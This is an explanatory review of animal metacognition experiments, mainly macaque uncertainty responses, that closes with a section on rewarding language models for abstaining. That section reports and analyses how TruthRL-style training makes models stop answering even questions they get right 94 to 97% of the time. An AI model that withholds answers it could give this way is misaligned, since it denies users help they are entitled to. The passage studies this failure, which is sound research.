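The researchers also fitted the metacognitive model to the response-strength model's predictions instead of the monkey's data. The two models differed by only 0.0013 on average. They then did the reverse, fitting the response-strength model to 17 simulated metacognitive subjects. Each subject had two thresholds, which ranged from 30 and 30, leaving no room to decline, to 14 and 46. As the gap between the thresholds widened, the best-fitting strength for declining rose smoothly, and a standard S-shaped curve explained 99.93% of the variation.

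The box example shows how close the two models are. If declining has strength *a* and the other strengths fall at rate *k*, the response-strength model declines whenever the impression lies between

1 − ln(*a*)/*k* and 60 + ln(*a*)/*k*.

With *a* at 0.10 and *k* at 0.1, these are 24.03 and 36.97. A subject with thresholds at those two points would make the same response as the model on every trial where it can decline. If it also split forced trials at 30.5, it would match the model there too. No number of further trials could distinguish the two, because they differ only in the names given to their internal quantities.

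The match is exact only if the thresholds are equally far from the middle, as they were in all 17 simulations. The response-strength model would need a further adjustment to fit a monkey that declined more sparse boxes than dense ones. Smith and his co-authors had argued in 2008 that one monkey's lopsided pattern of declining was strong evidence of monitoring. Crystal and Foote replied that the monkey was also biased towards answering "dense", and that a bias setting for each type of response could account for both shifts. This setting complicates the response-strength model, but the thresholds model doesn't explain the asymmetry either. Its thresholds can be set anywhere, so it would have fitted a shift in the other direction equally well.

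### What a good fit can establish

Smith and his two colleagues concluded in 2016 that the models are mathematical descriptions with no psychological content, and that researchers should remove them from the debate. The model will fit if an animal responds by learned strengths, but they are right that a good fit doesn't prove the animal responds that way. In their example, a person with an umbrella may be carrying it because of the sun rather than rain.

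They go too far if they mean that we learn nothing from a fit. When the response-strength model reproduces a result, we learn that the result can occur without monitoring, so it doesn't prove monitoring, though we don't learn how the animal produced it. Crystal and Foote mostly use the model in this way, and the 2016 finding supports them, because if the models make identical predictions, a curve of declines is not evidence for one over the other.

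We can put this in terms of odds:

odds on monitoring after the result = odds before × *P*(result | monitoring) / *P*(result | no monitoring).

When both models predict the result equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The result then gives no reason to change an earlier view about whether monitoring is likely.

Morgan's Canon is meant to settle what to believe in that situation. Crystal and Foote apply it by putting the burden of proof on anyone who claims a secondary representation. Jozefowiez and colleagues go further, saying that Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two adequate explanations, almost compels the conclusion that the animals have no metacognition. But this preference is about what to assume before the evidence comes in. It may be sensible, particularly if wrongly crediting animals with self-knowledge seems the worse mistake, but the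 good fit of a model with no monitoring doesn't strengthen the case for it.

Smith and his co-authors (2016) also doubt that the associative account is simpler. Both of their models had two adjustable parameters. They complain that associative theorists have moved from one cue to another, from avoidance of particular stimuli to reward history to response time, as experiments ruled each out. They say a single capacity to monitor uncertainty would explain results across perception, memory and number. The behavioural-economic model partly supports this complaint, since the effect of delay was added after the first version failed.

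Smith and colleagues' argument from human behaviour is weaker. Humans and monkeys often produce nearly identical curves. In a task that asked whether two boxes had the same density, the response patterns of two monkeys and six people had a correlation of 0.98, according to Smith and colleagues' 2009 review. They think it would be wasteful to explain the same curve by metacognition in people and by association in monkeys, but their own 2016 result shows that such a curve reveals little about the process behind it. Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest instead that a model without metacognition might also explain the human results.

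The same group had said in 2009 that accepting metacognition in animals would require a model that included it and explained the data better than the models without it. The thresholds model of 2016 is labelled metacognitive and has a slightly smaller error, but Smith and his co-authors rightly did not claim that it met this requirement. The requirement is meaningful only if the monitoring in the model changes what the model predicts.

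Models can settle an argument when their assumptions require a specific prediction. The 2016 reply gives an example from research on categories. One theory holds that animals store every example of a category separately and accept a new item if it is close enough to the stored ones. No item can be close to all of them, so the theory predicts that even a perfectly typical item will be accepted at less than the maximum rate. But a macaque accepted typical items at the maximum rate, and the model was off by about 10% for each type of item.

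The nearest equivalent for declining may be an experiment in which Smith's group made macaques do a second task during the box task. The second task disrupted declining far more than it disrupted the "sparse" and "dense" answers. The response-strength model can reproduce this, because lowering the strength of declining from 0.10 to 0.05 eliminates declining and leaves the answers to easy boxes unchanged. But the model doesn't explain why a second task would weaken declining in particular. The difference would be expected if declining depends on working memory and the two answers are habits. That still wouldn't show that the animal estimates its risk of error, since a response can require attention for other reasons.

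Crystal and Foote would set the Canon aside given enough evidence. If five tasks had simple explanations but two others could be explained only by metacognition, they would reinterpret all seven as metacognition, because using two explanations would no longer be simpler. Smith and colleagues argued in 2009 that the evidence from monkeys already justified this, because some monkeys had declined appropriately when the usual stimulus cues and rewards were missing. Subias and colleagues report a later consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the behaviour.

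### Whether using one's own impression is monitoring

The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains the experiments in first-order terms. As Crystal and Foote summarise his view, a monkey might represent, with more or less conviction, that the box is sparse, without representing anything about its own belief. Carruthers adds a "gate-keeping" mechanism that selects among goals of different strengths. Crystal and Foote think this mechanism is unnecessary, since the animal can simply make the strongest response.

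This view differs from the claim that the animals are merely conditioned, which Carruthers also rejects. He and J. Brendan Ritchie wrote in 2012 that conditioned responses to stimuli could not explain the experiments as a whole.

The behavioural-economic model shows how fine this distinction is. It calculates *P*(short | *x*), the probability that the noise was short, which is also the probability that the answer "short" would be right (the *p* in Chow's rule). The model was presented as free of any metacognitive construct, and we can read this probability as a fact about the noise. But 1 minus the same probability is the subject's risk of error in answering "short". Whether the model monitors itself then seems to depend on how we describe it.

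Smith and colleagues suggested in 2009 that being undecided might be special in itself. A pigeon that stops pressing a bar for food when it is full is responding to an internal state. Making a separate response to report that it couldn't tell whether it was hungry would be more complex. But in the response-strength model, the pigeon makes the separate response when its tendencies to eat and to stop are both weak, so an observer might mistake that response for a report of indecision.

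Some researchers think an animal can have metacognition without having beliefs about its own beliefs. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* describes a "procedural" form of metacognition, in which an animal can follow a rule as simple as seeking more information when something is hard to remember, without representing the rule. Researchers do generally require the animal to use private cues, meaning cues generated within it. A noisy impression arguably qualifies, since an experimenter who knows a box is at level 28 can't tell which presentations will look like level 23 to the animal. By this standard, the response-strength model already has part of what procedural metacognition requires.

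The response-strength model still doesn't monitor, because it never uses the impression to judge its risk of error, and an experimenter could observe the consequences. Suppose all levels are equally common and a box gives an impression of 23. If σ is 4, there is about a 97% chance that the box is sparse. If σ is 8, perhaps because the subject is tired, the chance is about 83%. If the payoffs make answering worthwhile only above a 90% chance of being right, a subject that took account of its unreliability would answer in the first case and decline in the second. The response-strength model would answer "sparse" both times, because at an impression of 23 that answer has a strength of 0.11, just above the 0.10 for declining.

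The change in reliability would have to be new to the subject, and nothing on the screen could signal it. If the experimenter always marked the less reliable trials with a red border, an animal could learn separate payoffs for boxes with and without the border, as the repaired behavioural-economic model does with delays.

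## Removing the reward for declining and ruling out other cues

In a response-strength model, an animal declines hard stimuli because past rewards have strengthened declining more than they have strengthened the answers to those stimuli. Since 2006, experimenters working mostly with rhesus macaques have tried to prevent both kinds of learning. They have stopped rewarding declines, kept the animals from seeing which answers were wrong, and moved them to unfamiliar tasks. Others have directly tested whether other cues could explain the declines, or looked in the brain for a signal the animal could be using.

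### Making declining earn nothing

In *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) monitor uncertainty during numerosity judgments*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2006) had two macaques judge whether displays of one to nine dots held more or fewer dots than a centre value, which was never shown. The monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor to "L" for less or "M" for more. A correct answer earned one food pellet, and a wrong one brought a 20-second timeout. Moving the cursor to "?" only ended the trial and started another, chosen at random. In some earlier experiments with monkeys, declining had brought a hint or a trial the monkey was sure to win.

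The experimenters used centre values from 3 to 7. The monkeys made most of their errors on the numbers next to the centre value, and they declined those numbers most often. A habit of declining one number would not have helped much, because four dots are hard to judge against a centre of 5 and easier against a centre of 7. A second experiment showed that the monkeys were responding to the number of dots rather than how much of the screen was lit.

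Crystal and Foote objected that choosing the "?" was still rewarded indirectly, because it avoided timeouts. They simulated the task with a response-strength model in which declining had the same strength for every display. The centre value was 5, and the model's estimate of the number of dots had noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. Each response took 2 seconds, the gap between trials was 1 second, and food and timeouts were the same as for the monkeys. As they raised the strength of declining from 0 to 1, food per minute rose to a peak and then fell, whereas it would have stayed constant if declining had no effect on reward. A monkey could therefore get more food by adjusting how readily it declined.

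The size of this hidden reward depends on how fast the monkey is earning food. Suppose it earns 6 pellets a minute, or one every 10 seconds. A 20-second timeout then costs it 2 pellets. Answering and declining otherwise take about the same time, so we can leave that time out of the comparison. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2

pellets on average, while declining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when *p* is above 2/3. At 12 pellets a minute the timeout costs 4 pellets and the threshold rises to 0.8. At 3 pellets a minute it costs 1 pellet and the threshold is 0.5, so a monkey with two answers to choose from would never gain by declining.

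Smith and colleagues replied in 2009 that declining gets an animal food faster only if it declines the right trials. In a hypothetical session that supports this, half the trials are so easy that the monkey is always right, the monkey can only guess on the other half, and each trial takes 3 seconds plus any timeout.

| What the monkey does | Pellets per minute |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | 5.6 |
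| Declines half of all trials at random | 4.1 |
| Declines only the hard trials | 10 |
| Declines everything | 0 |

Smith and colleagues concluded that the food-rate explanation assumes what it is meant to explain, because the animal must already have some way to monitor difficulty or the risk of error. The table supports the first part of this argument, but the animal need not monitor either one, since a response-strength model picks out the hard trials without monitoring anything. Food rate would only need to keep the animal's tendency to decline at a useful level. Crystal and Foote's simulation shows that such a level exists, but it does not show that the monkeys found it.

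Both monkeys had also earned food in earlier experiments by moving the joystick down, the movement that now selected the "?". Crystal and Foote think this history could have left a small lasting tendency to make the movement. They add that an animal would be unlikely to use a response that had never earned it a reward, let alone use it well. If they are right, hardly any experiment with a trained decline response could remove reward completely, and the evidence for monitoring would have to come from other controls.

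### Hiding which answers were wrong

An animal that gets food or a timeout after every answer can learn the average payoff for each stimulus, as the learner with four tones did. Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, tried to prevent this by delaying feedback. Two macaques classified boxes as sparse or dense in blocks of four trials and got no feedback until the end of each block, when they received all their food and then all their timeouts.

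In an example from Englund and Beran's *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, a monkey gets the first box right and the second wrong, declines the third, and gets the fourth right. It then receives two pellets in a row followed by one timeout, with nothing for the box it declined, so it can't tell which of its three answers was wrong.

Only one of the two monkeys still declined mainly the difficult boxes. He kept doing so when the experimenters moved him to new ranges of density, where he got brief immediate feedback on the easiest boxes but none on the hard ones.

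The boxes had 26 levels of density, and levels 1 to 13 counted as sparse. This monkey leaned towards "dense", and was equally likely to give either answer at level 9. When he answered, he was correct on 95% of the boxes at level 6 but only 24% of those at level 13, yet he declined the two levels equally often. A learner that stored average payoffs would have declined level 13 far more, because answering there brought so many timeouts. His declines instead depended on how far a box was from level 9.

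Delayed feedback doesn't completely hide the payoffs. A block containing a level 13 box would still tend to end in more timeouts than a block without one, so a very patient learner might work out that such boxes tended to lead to timeouts. This monkey declined equally often at levels 6 and 13, which is good evidence that he had not worked this out. It is much weaker evidence that he was judging his error risk, which was about 76% at level 13 and 5% at level 6. Englund and Beran call such mismatches a form of metacognitive illusion. A person who had put the boundary between sparse and dense in the wrong place would also feel sure of many wrong answers.

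The response-strength model produces the same pattern once it includes a bias towards "dense". Crystal and Foote note that the monkey classified easy boxes more accurately than hard ones, and they need no other evidence to assume that his answers differed in strength. The model does not depend on how he acquired those strengths. Le Pelley's learning model also reproduced the main features of results with delayed feedback, so delaying feedback may not fully rule out stored values.

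### Changing the task as well as the feedback

Couchman and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, combined this kind of feedback with a series of different tasks. Monkeys and people both received only a summary at the end of each block of trials. A monkey that had learned to classify boxes by density might next have to classify lines as shorter or longer, or ellipses as rounder or flatter. In some tasks, the number of lit pixels was no help. The monkeys still declined the most difficult trials.

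A learned habit of declining boxes of middling density wouldn't help an animal that is now judging ellipses. A constant tendency to decline would still carry over to the new task, as in the transfer tests that Crystal and Foote analysed. The first few trials of a new task don't distinguish that tendency from monitoring, because either would lead an animal to decline most of them.

Smith and colleagues put more weight on how abstract the task is. They cite a 1997 experiment by Shields, Smith and Washburn in which monkeys judged whether two boxes had the same density. The experiment mixed trials at several overall densities, so the difficulty lay in the relation between the boxes and not in how either one looked. Smith and colleagues argue that the more sophisticated the judgement, the less plausible it is to treat declining as a reaction to a stimulus. They say nobody would call it stimulus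 control if an animal could report being unsure whether a proof of God's existence was circular.

Crystal and Foote reply that declining can have a simple explanation even when the task is complex, and they seem to be right. Comparing two boxes may take considerable intelligence, but once the animal has an impression of "nearly the same", the choice between answering and declining could be as crude as it was for single boxes. The abstract tasks do rule out simple avoidance of a particular sight or sound, which was a serious possibility for the dolphin.

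### Comparing "uncertain" with a rewarded "middle"

If declining is just a third category, for stimuli that are neither sparse nor dense, then an animal that can learn the category should also learn to decline. Beran, Smith and colleagues tested this in *The psychological organization of "uncertainty" responses and "middle" responses* (2009), using six capuchin monkeys and boxes at 42 levels of density. In one task, a capuchin could decline the difficult boxes, which were those of intermediate density, and go on to the next trial. In the other, it could earn food by choosing "middle" for those same boxes. Each animal alternated between the two tasks.

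The capuchins used "middle" readily and accurately, but they hardly declined at all. The researchers then made declining much more valuable by raising the timeout to 90 seconds and dropping the easiest boxes, so that an animal could no longer get plenty of pellets if it guessed at the hard ones. A correct trial took about 3 seconds, so an error could take up the time of 30 trials. Even a capuchin getting only 2 pellets a minute would lose 3 pellets to each timeout, so it should have declined any box it had less than a 75% chance of getting right. Five of the six still barely declined. The sixth declined appropriately, but perhaps only because the repeated switching had taught it to treat "uncertain" and "middle" as the same response.

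The food-rate explanation does not easily account for this. The capuchins had a stronger incentive to decline than the macaques in the dot experiment, and they could clearly learn how to respond to boxes of middling density. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about pigeons, which learn associations very well but often fail these tests even when declining earns food.

But a correct "middle" brought food, whereas declining only avoided a possible loss, and an animal might learn much faster from getting food than from avoiding a timeout. Capuchins also tolerate risk well. According to Subias and colleagues, Beran's group later changed the rewards and got capuchins to decline more on trials they were likely to fail, though still not often. The comparison shows that most of these animals did not treat "uncertain" as another name for "middle", but it can't show what leads a macaque to decline.

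### Testing the rival cues directly

Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, compared seven explanations for monkeys' choices in a computerised memory task. Instead of an option to decline a test, the monkeys had an option to see the answer again before taking it. It would make sense to use this option only when their memory was poor. One hypothesis was that the monkeys monitored their memory, and the other six could explain the same choices without such monitoring.

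| Rival hypothesis | How a monkey could come to look again at the right times |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cue | It has learned to look again after hesitating, or after some other behaviour of its own |
| Rote learning | It has learned which response pays off in each kind of trial |
| Violated expectation | Something unusual or missing in the trial prompts it to look |
| Response competition | It isn't strongly drawn to any answer, so looking wins by default |
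| General search | It keeps looking until it sees the answer, and then responds |
| Posture | It holds its body towards the right place, and looks again if it has no such position to go by |

Basile and colleagues found no evidence for any of the six. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether through natural variation or because the experimenters had weakened it. The researchers also found limited evidence that the monkeys relied on how easily a memory came to mind.

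The researchers concluded that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a cue for seeking information. Crystal and Foote would not count that alone as metamemory. The finding on response competition is evidence against the simplest version of their model, in which a faint memory matters only because it leaves the animal weakly drawn to the possible answers. But the monkeys could still have learned to look again whenever a memory was faint.

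Subias and colleagues describe further work on response competition that used a more natural test. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen, and the animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. If the animal looks only because its urge to choose is weak, better food should strengthen that urge and make it look less often. Apes and macaques did not look less often for better food. In one study, apes even looked more often when they had already seen where the better food went, perhaps out of caution or because the food was nice to look at.

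Washburn and colleagues disrupted a macaque's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and the animal still declined memory tests appropriately. This makes it unlikely that something on the screen guided its choices, but the result came from a single monkey.

Monkeys sometimes rely on external cues even in experiments of this kind. Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon varied the contrast of the images in a matching task. The contrast affected how confidently the monkeys bet on their answers, but not how often they were right. People make the same sort of mistake, so some researchers see these errors as a sign that monkeys and people judge their memories in similar ways. This matters for test design because an animal may be able to monitor its memory and still follow a misleading feature of the picture.

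### Adding a second task

The earlier example of a second task disrupting macaques' declines comes from *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques* (Smith, Coutinho and colleagues, 2013). Four macaques classified boxes by density as "sparse", "middle" or "dense". On some trials they also had to hold something in memory, and this disrupted declining far more than it disrupted any of the three answers.

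Like declining, the "middle" response applies to boxes between two extremes, so the fact that it persisted suggests that declining is not just one more perceptual category. Smith and colleagues interpreted declining as a higher-level decision that depends especially on working memory and attention. The response-strength model can reproduce this effect but does not explain it.

Carruthers explains the result using working memory but not metacognition. He suggests that an animal mentally rehearses the actions open to it, and that imagining a risky answer produces an unpleasant feeling which leads it to decline. A second task would interfere with this rehearsal, so his explanation fits the result as well as uncertainty monitoring does. In both explanations the animal makes a controlled decision, unlike in the simplest associative ones.

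### Signals in the brain

Researchers can only infer from behaviour what signal an animal is using. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues looked for one by recording from single neurons in rats sorting mixtures of two odours. The mixtures nearest the boundary between the categories were the hardest. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes involved in judging likely outcomes, fired at rates that matched a mathematical model of confidence. In a version of the task with delayed rewards, rats were willing to wait longer when the model predicted higher confidence.

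The model predicts that as the boxes of pixels from the previous section get easier, confidence rises on trials the subject gets right and falls on trials it gets wrong. Confidence here is the distance between an impression and the boundary. With a boundary at 30.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 4, that distance averages 4.3 on right trials and 2.4 on wrong ones for boxes at level 28. For the easier boxes at level 24, it averages 6.9 on right trials and 1.7 on wrong ones. Confidence falls on wrong trials because the impression of an easy box has to be very misleading to cross the boundary at all, and it usually only just crosses.

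A stored average payoff for each odour mixture would not produce this difference, because before any reward arrives, that average is the same whether the rat has just chosen correctly or not. Kepecs and colleagues therefore argued that learned links between odours and outcomes could not readily explain the neurons' activity. This result goes beyond Foote and Crystal's experiment with rats and noises, because it shows that a rat's brain carries information about whether a particular choice is likely to be right. It does not show that the rat monitors itself, because the signal could be the distance between the rat's impression of the mixture and its decision boundary, which models with no monitoring also use.

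*Metacognition in human decision-making* describes a similar study in monkeys by Kiani and Shadlen. The monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on some trials they could take a smaller but certain reward instead. The researchers recorded from a part of the parietal cortex where activity builds up as a monkey gathers evidence for a choice. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, later showed that shortly before the monkey reports its choice, neurons there carry information about whether that choice is correct. They calculated that this information would produce the usual behavioural signs of confidence in people. *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* notes that rats also have orbitofrontal neurons that fire more when confidence is low.

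Subias and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers temporarily impaired parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at judging their answers but answered the questions as accurately as before, so judging an answer involves at least one step that producing it does not.

One of these studies, *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* (Cai and colleagues, 2022), also tested hesitation as a cue. The researchers measured how long four macaques would wait for a possible reward after answering. All four had an M-ratio above zero in both a memory task and a perceptual task, meaning that their waiting times separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. According to Subias and colleagues, the monkeys used their reaction times to judge their answers only when the researchers disrupted the prefrontal cortex. They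 seem to have used better information when that area was working normally. This is useful evidence because many of the earlier betting and declining experiments could not exclude the animal's own slowness as a cue.

### Which animals the evidence supports

Subias and colleagues graded the evidence for each primate by whether it had passed several kinds of test with suitable controls.

| Animals | Grade | Main limits of the evidence |
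|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas | High | Much of it comes from looking into tubes or under cups |
| Rhesus macaques | High | Most animals had long training on computer tasks |
| Bonobos, Japanese and lion-tailed macaques, Guinea baboons | Moderate | Researchers have used only one kind of test with each |
| Capuchins | Moderate | They seldom decline, and often look when they don't need to |
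| Three species of lemur | Low | There is only one study, and the animals may not have understood transparent tubes |

Great apes received a high grade, but they have not succeeded on every test. When orangutans and gorillas could give up a memory test for a smaller, guaranteed reward, they generally did so when they lacked the information they needed. But when they had to choose before the test, only one orangutan and one gorilla chose appropriately. Chimpanzees have done better on tests where an animal must set off for its reward before learning whether it was right. They left early more often after correct answers than after errors. Some capuchins passed a similar test, though less consistently.

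The evidence is by far the broadest for rhesus macaques. They are the only species that researchers have tested with all of these methods: unrewarded declines, delayed feedback, memory tests, bets, added mental load and brain disruption. But different monkeys took part in different experiments, and a few of the most important results depend on one or two animals. Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive.

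The evidence for metacognition in animals other than primates has become stronger but is still unclear. *Animal Metacognition: A Decade of Progress* (Beran, 2019) mentions pigeons that learned to ask for more information during difficult discriminations and then did so in new ones, and others that asked for hints more often while they were still learning a sequence. Newer experiments with rats, designed around what rats do naturally, have also given stronger results. Crystal was still sceptical in 2019, and wanted researchers to run a model with no metacognition on each new experiment before claiming that an animal had shown metacognition.

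### What the critics now dispute

Beran reports that the argument over associative learning has mostly died down. Most researchers accept that some animals make flexible, controlled decisions in these tests. A harder question is whether an animal must think about its own mind to make such decisions.

Carruthers and Williams still think that a monkey that declines is weighing the risk in its options, and that an ape that looks into a tube is simply curious. They cite their study with Nicholson and others, in which people took a test with a decline option and separately stated how confident they were in their answers. How well people did on one had little or nothing to do with how well they did on the other. Autistic participants did as well as others on the decline test, but were less accurate in stating their confidence. Stated confidence was also related to how well people could read other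 minds. Carruthers and Williams concluded that the decline test does not measure genuine metacognition.

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, uses the same kind of separation to argue for two forms of metacognition. In one experiment she describes, children aged three and a half learned which animals went with which objects, then chose an answer and rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. Proust thinks the children could sense whether they were right, from feelings such as how easily the answer came, before they could describe their own knowledge. On her account, an animal can use feedback from its own thinking, as well as food and timeouts, to learn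 which feelings go with success.

Both positions allow that a monkey may decline because of a feeling, without the thought "I don't know". They differ over whether to call this metacognition. Proust counts it as a basic form of metacognition if the feeling tracks how well the monkey's own thinking is going. Carruthers and Williams reserve the word for cases where the animal represents its own state of mind. Englund and Beran say the research conclusively rules out association alone as an explanation, but they take no position on whether animals represent their own states of mind, because it is hard to see how an animal without language could show it.

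The wider debate is also unresolved. *Submetacognition* (2026), a conference paper, starts from Cecilia Heyes's claim that an ape could lead a rival to poorer food without any idea of what the rival was thinking. It looks for an account of metacognition that assumes similarly little.

Monitoring one's own risk of error is a less demanding standard than the one Carruthers and Williams set. There is good evidence that rhesus macaques meet it for some of their memories, because the most obvious external cues, learned payoffs and hesitation cannot explain all of their results. It is still unclear whether a macaque treats a faint memory as a sign that it would probably answer wrongly, a gap Crystal and Foote identified in 2009. To test this, researchers would need to change how reliable the macaque's memories were without signalling the change, like the change in the tired subject's impressions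 of the boxes.

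## What reward for abstaining teaches a language model

Developers set a language model's reward for abstaining and can record each time they give it, whereas researchers can only estimate what a macaque has learned from years of pellets and timeouts. In 2025, Voudouris and colleagues gave the animal task to artificial agents that learn from rewards and to models that process images and text. Most of the evidence, though, comes from developers who reward abstention to reduce false answers.

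### How the training works

TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a language model +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. By Chow's rule, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. TruthRL trains the model on these rewards with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning.

For each training question, the model writes several responses, often eight, and a grader marks them. GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average, then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If two of the eight responses are right, three are wrong and three are abstentions, the average reward is (2 − 3)/8, or −0.125. The abstentions are slightly above average, so the model becomes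 more likely to abstain on this question. If four responses were right, two wrong and two abstentions, the average would be +0.25 and the model would become less likely to abstain. An abstention is above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

The grader has the answer key during training, so this works even if the model doesn't monitor anything. The rewards act much like the payoffs for the learner with four tones. But that learner kept a separate average for each tone, whereas a language model uses the same internal weights for every question, so an update on one question changes how often the model abstains on others, including questions it has never seen.

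Developers usually add a penalty to keep training from changing the model more than necessary. The penalty is a small number β, often 0.001, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If the original model answered most questions, this penalty might keep the trained model from declining them all.

Reward for abstaining does not always teach a model to abstain only on some questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's rewards on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into a search engine. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question. With larger batches, its accuracy also fell early in training, though less severely.

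Gao and colleagues traced this to groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always earns an above-average reward. These were the most common of the groups that could affect how often the model abstained. Once every response was an abstention, all the rewards were equal, so no response earned more than the average and the model stopped learning.

### Why the penalty fails to hold the model back

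Che and colleagues analysed this kind of collapse mathematically. Let π be the model's chance of answering a question, *v* the log-odds of answering, ln(π/(1 − π)), and *v*₀ the log-odds before training. If *p* is the chance that the answer would be right and λ is the cost of an error, training changes *v* by two pushes:

from the reward: π(1 − π) × [(1 + λ)*p* − λ],

from the penalty: −π(1 − π) × β(*v* − *v*₀).

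The square bracket in the first line is the average payoff from answering, so the reward pushes the model in the right direction on each question. But both pushes contain the factor π(1 − π), which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. The table applies the formulas to a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points, β is 0.001, and the model starts with an 88% chance of answering.

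| Chance of answering | Push towards abstaining, from the reward | Push back, from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.00007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |

The reward has less effect as answers become rare, because a model that answers once in ten thousand attempts hardly ever produces an answer to compare with its abstentions. The penalty's effect also weakens. KL divergence, in the form that developers use, weights each response by how often the trained model now gives it, so a response the model has almost stopped giving counts for very little. Even if the model never answered this question again, the penalty would be only about 0.002 points, while answering it loses 2.85 points on average. Che and colleagues note that KL divergence calculated in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, which would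 prevent total abstention.

The model should abstain on this question, because when an error loses 4.5 points, it should answer only if it is at least 82% likely to be right. Abstention does harm when it spreads to questions the model can answer. If the model could adjust its chance of answering separately for each question, each chance would settle close to what Chow's rule prescribes. But in a language model, the decisions to answer different questions share a readout, which means the model computes them from the same weights.

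Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, and the model gets 25% of them right, while the other 20% are easy, and it gets 95% of them right. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Weighted by frequency, the hard questions push the shared tendency to answer down by 2.5, and the easy ones push it up by only 0.145. The model could learn to treat the two kinds differently, but if its internal confidence signal varies only within a limited range, it first has to amplify that signal a great deal. By then it may be answering so rarely that it learns almost nothing.

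A developer would have to track coverage as well as average reward to notice this collapse. In the example, a model averages about −2.36 points a question if it answers everything, 0 if it answers nothing, and +0.145 if it answers only the easy questions. Going from answering everything to answering nothing therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. The average reward would rise quickly and level off, as it does in successful training.

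### Silencing questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a mixture of hard and easy trivia questions much like the one in the example. The model had to begin each response with a symbol for either answering or abstaining, so the researchers could read its exact chance of answering. They then looked at 500 easy questions kept out of training.

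In all three runs, the model's median chance of answering these questions fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten updates, and to at most 0.002% by update 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, as an experimenter does with an animal on forced trials, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had not become more likely to be wrong.

In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median chance of answering the easy questions then stayed at 100%, so in the original runs the reward for abstaining on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of those runs, the researchers measured the push from the reward as zero and the push from the penalty as almost zero, as the formulas predict.

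In a single run, a 7B model, several times larger, started out answering only 51% of the questions it could get right when it had the option to abstain. Its median chance of answering easy questions still collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 more. It later recovered to a median of 100% but a mean of only 65%, so it still declined to answer many of these questions. In the matching control, the median rose to 93% within ten updates. The same starting model therefore learned to answer or decline the same kind of question depending on what it was rewarded for on other questions.

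Che and colleagues designed the training mixture in these experiments so that a model would lose points overall by answering everything. They tested only one family of models, and did not test models that can refuse in their own words. But the collapse that Gao and colleagues reported came from free-form responses, and it seems to have the same explanation. Before training, their model got 38.7% of the Natural Questions right, so under TruthRL's rewards it would have lost points overall by answering everything. TruthRL can work well when answering everything would not lose points overall, and Che and colleagues suggest that this may be why some developers have reported success with it.

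### How group normalisation changes the threshold

GRPO usually also divides each response's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Che and colleagues found that this step, called group normalisation, can change the penalty that the developers chose.

Suppose the model almost always abstains, and a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is right, its reward is 0.875 above the group average and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so its normalised score is +2.65. If the answer is wrong and the penalty for an error is 4.5 points, its reward is 3.94 below average and the standard deviation is about 1.49, so its score is −2.65. A penalty of 9 points would give the same score. Right and wrong answers therefore count equally, and the model learns to answer more often when *p*, its chance of being right,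 is above 0.5 and less often when it is below.

The threshold becomes 0.5 only while answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When answers are common, the stated penalty still matters. With a penalty of 4.5, if the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, training pushes it towards abstaining when it often answers that question and towards answering when it rarely does. Its chance of answering settles at roughly one divided by the number of responses per group. The group size, which the developers may have chosen to save computing time, therefore determines how often the model abstains on such questions.

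Che and colleagues trained only a small decision component on top of a fixed model and confirmed that the stated penalty stops mattering. When answers were rare, penalties of 4 and 9 pushed the component equally hard. They trained their full language models without normalisation, so it did not cause the collapse in those models.

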